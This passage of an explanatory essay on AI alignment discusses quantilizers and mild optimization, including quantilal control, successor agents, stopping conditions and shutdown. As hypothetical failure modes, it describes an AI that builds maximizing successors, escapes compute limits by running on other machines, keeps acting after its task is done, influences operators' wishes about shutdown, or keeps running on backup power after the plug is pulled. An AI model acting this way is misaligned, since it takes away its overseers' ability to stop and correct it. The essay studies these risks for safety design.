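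The method is also practical to compute for small problems. Linear programming finds the guaranteed value in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy's original algorithm then found a policy as close to quantilal as desired by repeatedly testing how much probability each action could have without lowering that value. A later version finds an exact policy, also in polynomial time, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than maximizing. The online reference entry *Quantilization* still describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. That is still true for open-ended engineering, because nobody can list all the states in advance.

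Kosoy's cost assumption suits harms that depend on the current state, such as acid on the floor. If a harm depends on a combination of earlier actions, the designers can include those actions in the state, for example by recording which cleaning agents the system has used. But if each state records the entire history, σ reaches most states very rarely, and the method becomes much like selecting whole plans.

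### Projects that invent their own tools

Quantilal control has a particular problem with inventions. A quantilal policy never enters a state that the baseline policy σ never reaches, because any time spent there would be an infinite proportional increase over σ. No existing laboratory routine leads to a working tissue assembler, so a quantilal policy with those routines as its baseline would never build one.

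Kosoy planned to extend the method to worlds the system has to learn about, with an adviser in place of a fixed σ. In a later scheme, the base distribution is what the user would do over a whole maneuver, and the score is the user's own estimate of eventual success. Kosoy argued that consulting a person this way avoids the problem of repeated selection. A human-blind engineering AI can't use the scheme because it would have to predict the user's behavior and judgments.

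Selecting each step separately suits routine work that leaves the laboratory unchanged. In a project that invents its own tools, however, a machine built in step 3 determines what steps 4 to 20 can do. Harms from steps that depend on each other tend to combine, so the designers need a limit on the whole plan. Since nobody knows at the outset which tools will work, the plan has to include instructions for each possible result.

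This takes a lot of computation, because each of the million or so options that the system has to score is now a complete project, inventions included. One researcher suggested avoiding this by training a second network to find harmful behavior while the first network learns to choose well against it. This would protect only against harms that the second network can learn to detect. The designers would also need evidence about the average harm of complete projects, and they have far fewer projects than laboratory steps to learn from.

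One compromise would be a fixed allowance of selection for the whole project. The system could choose a different q at each step, as long as the product of these values never fell below, say, 0.001. It could then select at q = 0.1 in three difficult steps and draw the other 17 from γ without selecting. Hidden costs would rise by a factor of at most 1,000, however they combine. This might suit a project with a few hard inventions and a lot of routine work, but a factor of 1,000 is too small for the strawberry task if only one plan in a million works.

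### Whether a quantilizer builds another quantilizer

A long project might invent another AI as a tool. A satisficer may well build a maximizer, since that is often an effective way to reach its threshold. Taylor argues, in MIRI's summary, that building a maximizer isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer has to spread its choices over the top fraction of the base distribution γ, so it will rarely delegate to a maximizer if doing so is "bizarre" under γ.

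In the earlier example, the chance of building a maximizer was at most one in 10,000 for a single choice. Over 20 such choices, it is at most one in 500. The limit is much weaker if the system can assemble a maximizer from ordinary actions, such as buying processors, writing a search routine and connecting it to the equipment. If five such actions each have a probability of 0.1 under γ, all five occur together once in 100,000 projects, but step-by-step selection at q = 0.1 could produce them all every time.

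Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizing "tiles", meaning that a quantilizer would build successors that also quantilize. They point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. Existing results on agents that can trust their successors cover only limited cases, such as satisficers with a threshold. An agent that trusts its successors because it trusts its own reasoning tends to become inconsistent. An agent that trusts them without a reason may put off a task forever, because a successor could always do it later.

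Taylor's argument and this objection are compatible. The cap limits how often a quantilizer can build a maximizer, but it gives the system no preference for building anything milder. Suppose 1% of the plans in γ build a maximizing helper, another 1% build a quantilizing helper, and the maximizing helper gets the best score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always builds the maximizer, and one with q = 0.02 builds it half the time. Yudkowsky considers the key advance of quantilizers to be that they are not indifferent to rewriting themselves as maximizers, but that depends on such rewriting being rare in γ.

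Even a successor that quantilizes could be dangerous. If each generation uses its predecessor's choices as its base distribution and selects at q = 0.1, the limit on hidden harm grows tenfold per generation and is a million times higher after six.

### What "rare" means without people

If γ comes from human behavior, the designers can ask how often people hand a job over to a maximizer. One commenter noted that such a distribution could include creating a successor, but wouldn't include a quantilizer rewriting itself, because people aren't quantilizers. Engineers use optimization software every day, so the designers would still have to decide how powerful and independent a program must be before it counts as a maximizer.

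If the AI has no models of humans, its designers can compare the probability of delegation with the probability of success. Let m be the probability under γ of handing the task to a maximizer. By the earlier calculation for catastrophes, m has to be far smaller than p, the probability of success. For the strawberry task, m has to be about one in a billion.

The base distributions without people give little reason to expect this. Under random actions, both success and delegation are extremely unlikely, and nobody knows which is less likely. If γ favors short descriptions, delegation may be common among successful plans because a search program has a short description. A γ that favors low impact should help, but attainable utility preservation measures changes in the system's own abilities, which may hardly change if a helper becomes powerful and doesn't take orders. If γ is a forecast of what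 would happen anyway, m includes the chance that some other laboratory builds a maximizer, and that chance depends on people. m is zero only if the output is limited to a narrow format, such as a chain of amino acids.

The cap applies to maximizers even if nobody can define "maximizer", but estimating m requires a definition, and the boundary is unclear. As Yudkowsky points out, a thermostat pushes part of the world toward one temperature, and many systems optimize harder than a thermostat without being complete agents. He would not call a plan to build a hard-optimizing AI mild just because it takes little effort. A sufficiently intelligent person who wanted to avoid work might build such an AI. A plan to build an AI that optimizes mildly could count as mild.

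The designers might also limit the system's computing power. Taylor and colleagues (2016) observe that many AI systems are mild optimizers only because they lack resources, and that game makers restrict how far ahead their chess programs search. Limiting computing power requires no model of people, but it stops working if the system can rewrite itself or run calculations on other machines. Taylor and colleagues think that if researchers could remove the system's incentive to do so, developers might be able to adjust its capabilities until it could achieve only good-enough results.

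### Making the system stop

Even without a successor, the system needs some reason to stop after making the second strawberry, and lowering q doesn't provide one. Suppose that 10% of the plans in γ make the copy and then stop, with a 0.96 chance of success. Another 10% make the copy and keep guarding it, with a 0.97 chance, and the rest fail. A quantilizer stops half the time with q = 0.2 and always keeps guarding with q = 0.1. A threshold of 0.95 accepts both kinds of plan, so it doesn't ensure that the system stops either.

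When the base distribution γ comes from human behavior, getting the system to stop takes almost no extra design work, because technicians stop when they finish their work. For a system without models of humans, the designers have to build stopping into the task, the score or the form of the plans.

A limited task gives the AI no reason to make a third strawberry, but the wording of the task matters. Taylor and colleagues describe a satisficer that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which meets the target easily. Asking for an exact number prevents this, but it doesn't prevent the endless checking described earlier.

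Another proposal is to make the limited task easy. The designers would cap the score at one paperclip and give the AI some wire, simple machinery for melting and stretching steel, and a pair of manipulator arms. They can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists because they could probably make a paperclip with this equipment themselves, and many similar plans should be safe too. This is a good way to raise p, but it relies on people foreseeing a solution, and nobody could put together an equivalent kit for copying a strawberry.

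A time limit is easy to express physically. The score could depend only on what is on the plate after 30 days, so nothing the system does on day 31 improves it. A deadline also limits compounding, since five steps at q = 0.1 give a factor of at most 100,000 instead of 10²⁰. But a shorter project is harder, which lowers p, and plans that finish in time may use more dangerous methods. The system also has no reason to switch off its machinery on day 31, because leaving it running doesn't lower the score.

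The designers could add a physical end condition. A plan would succeed only if, at the deadline, nothing in a sealed chamber was moving or drawing power and the chamber gave off no more heat than two strawberries do. Engineers can measure most of this, unlike compliance with a general ban on side effects. They would also need to check that nothing had left the chamber. A dormant machine that restarts a month later would still pass the test.

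Making the end condition part of the score loosens the limit on hidden costs. If only one successful plan in 1,000 leaves everything off, p falls from one in a million to one in a billion, and the limit rises from 950,000 to 950 million times γ's average. It would be better to build the ending into the plan format, so that every plan γ can produce finishes by cutting the power to the chamber. That keeps p about the same, but it doesn't turn off machines with their own power supply.

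A low-impact term gives the system a more general reason to stop, because any activity after the copy exists can only add to its impact. However, the term also penalizes the benefits of success. Taylor and colleagues suggest asking the operator which effects are acceptable. A human-blind system could print a list of expected physical effects and wait for approval without predicting the answer, but if it learned from many such answers, it would begin to model the operator.

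### Why mildness needs the other two

Yudkowsky treats mild optimization, low impact and limited tasks as complements, because each helps with a weakness of another. When asked to paint one car pink, a system with a limited task may put enormous effort into making sure that the car is pink. A low-impact system may work just as hard to remove the last trace of its side effects, and that effort may cause an impact measure with only a subtle flaw to fail. A mild system without the other two properties may find an easy plan that happens to turn whole galaxies into pink cars.

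If a system has all three properties, it needs only one car, has a reason to leave the rest of the world alone, and doesn't push either aim to its limit. Mildness would then make the design somewhat less dependent on its other parts, but Yudkowsky warns against relying on that. Designers should remove every flaw they know of from each part and keep the other parts as protection against flaws they have missed.

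An engineering AI without models of humans can be given a limited task if its designers can identify the task's object, such as a strawberry, in its world model. The task can have a deadline and an end condition inside a chamber, and the AI can choose actions by a quantilizer's selection rule. It can also have the part of a low-impact term that is based on physical abilities, though that part may miss a slow poison. But its designers lack good evidence that its base distribution γ is harmless over a whole project, and a flawed impact term is a poor substitute for that evidence when q has to be one in a million.

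The system's ignorance of people does help with shutdown in one respect. Taylor and colleagues note that if a system is rewarded for shutting down when people want it to, it has a reason to make them want that. A system that knows nothing about people can't plan to influence their wishes. But it may learn from laboratory records that the power sometimes fails, and plans that include a backup battery will then score slightly higher. An operator who pulls the plug could find the machinery still running, even though the system had no idea that anyone might want to stop it. The designers can prevent this by requiring everything in the chamber to run from a single supply with a switch outside, but they have to anticipate backup batteries before the project starts.
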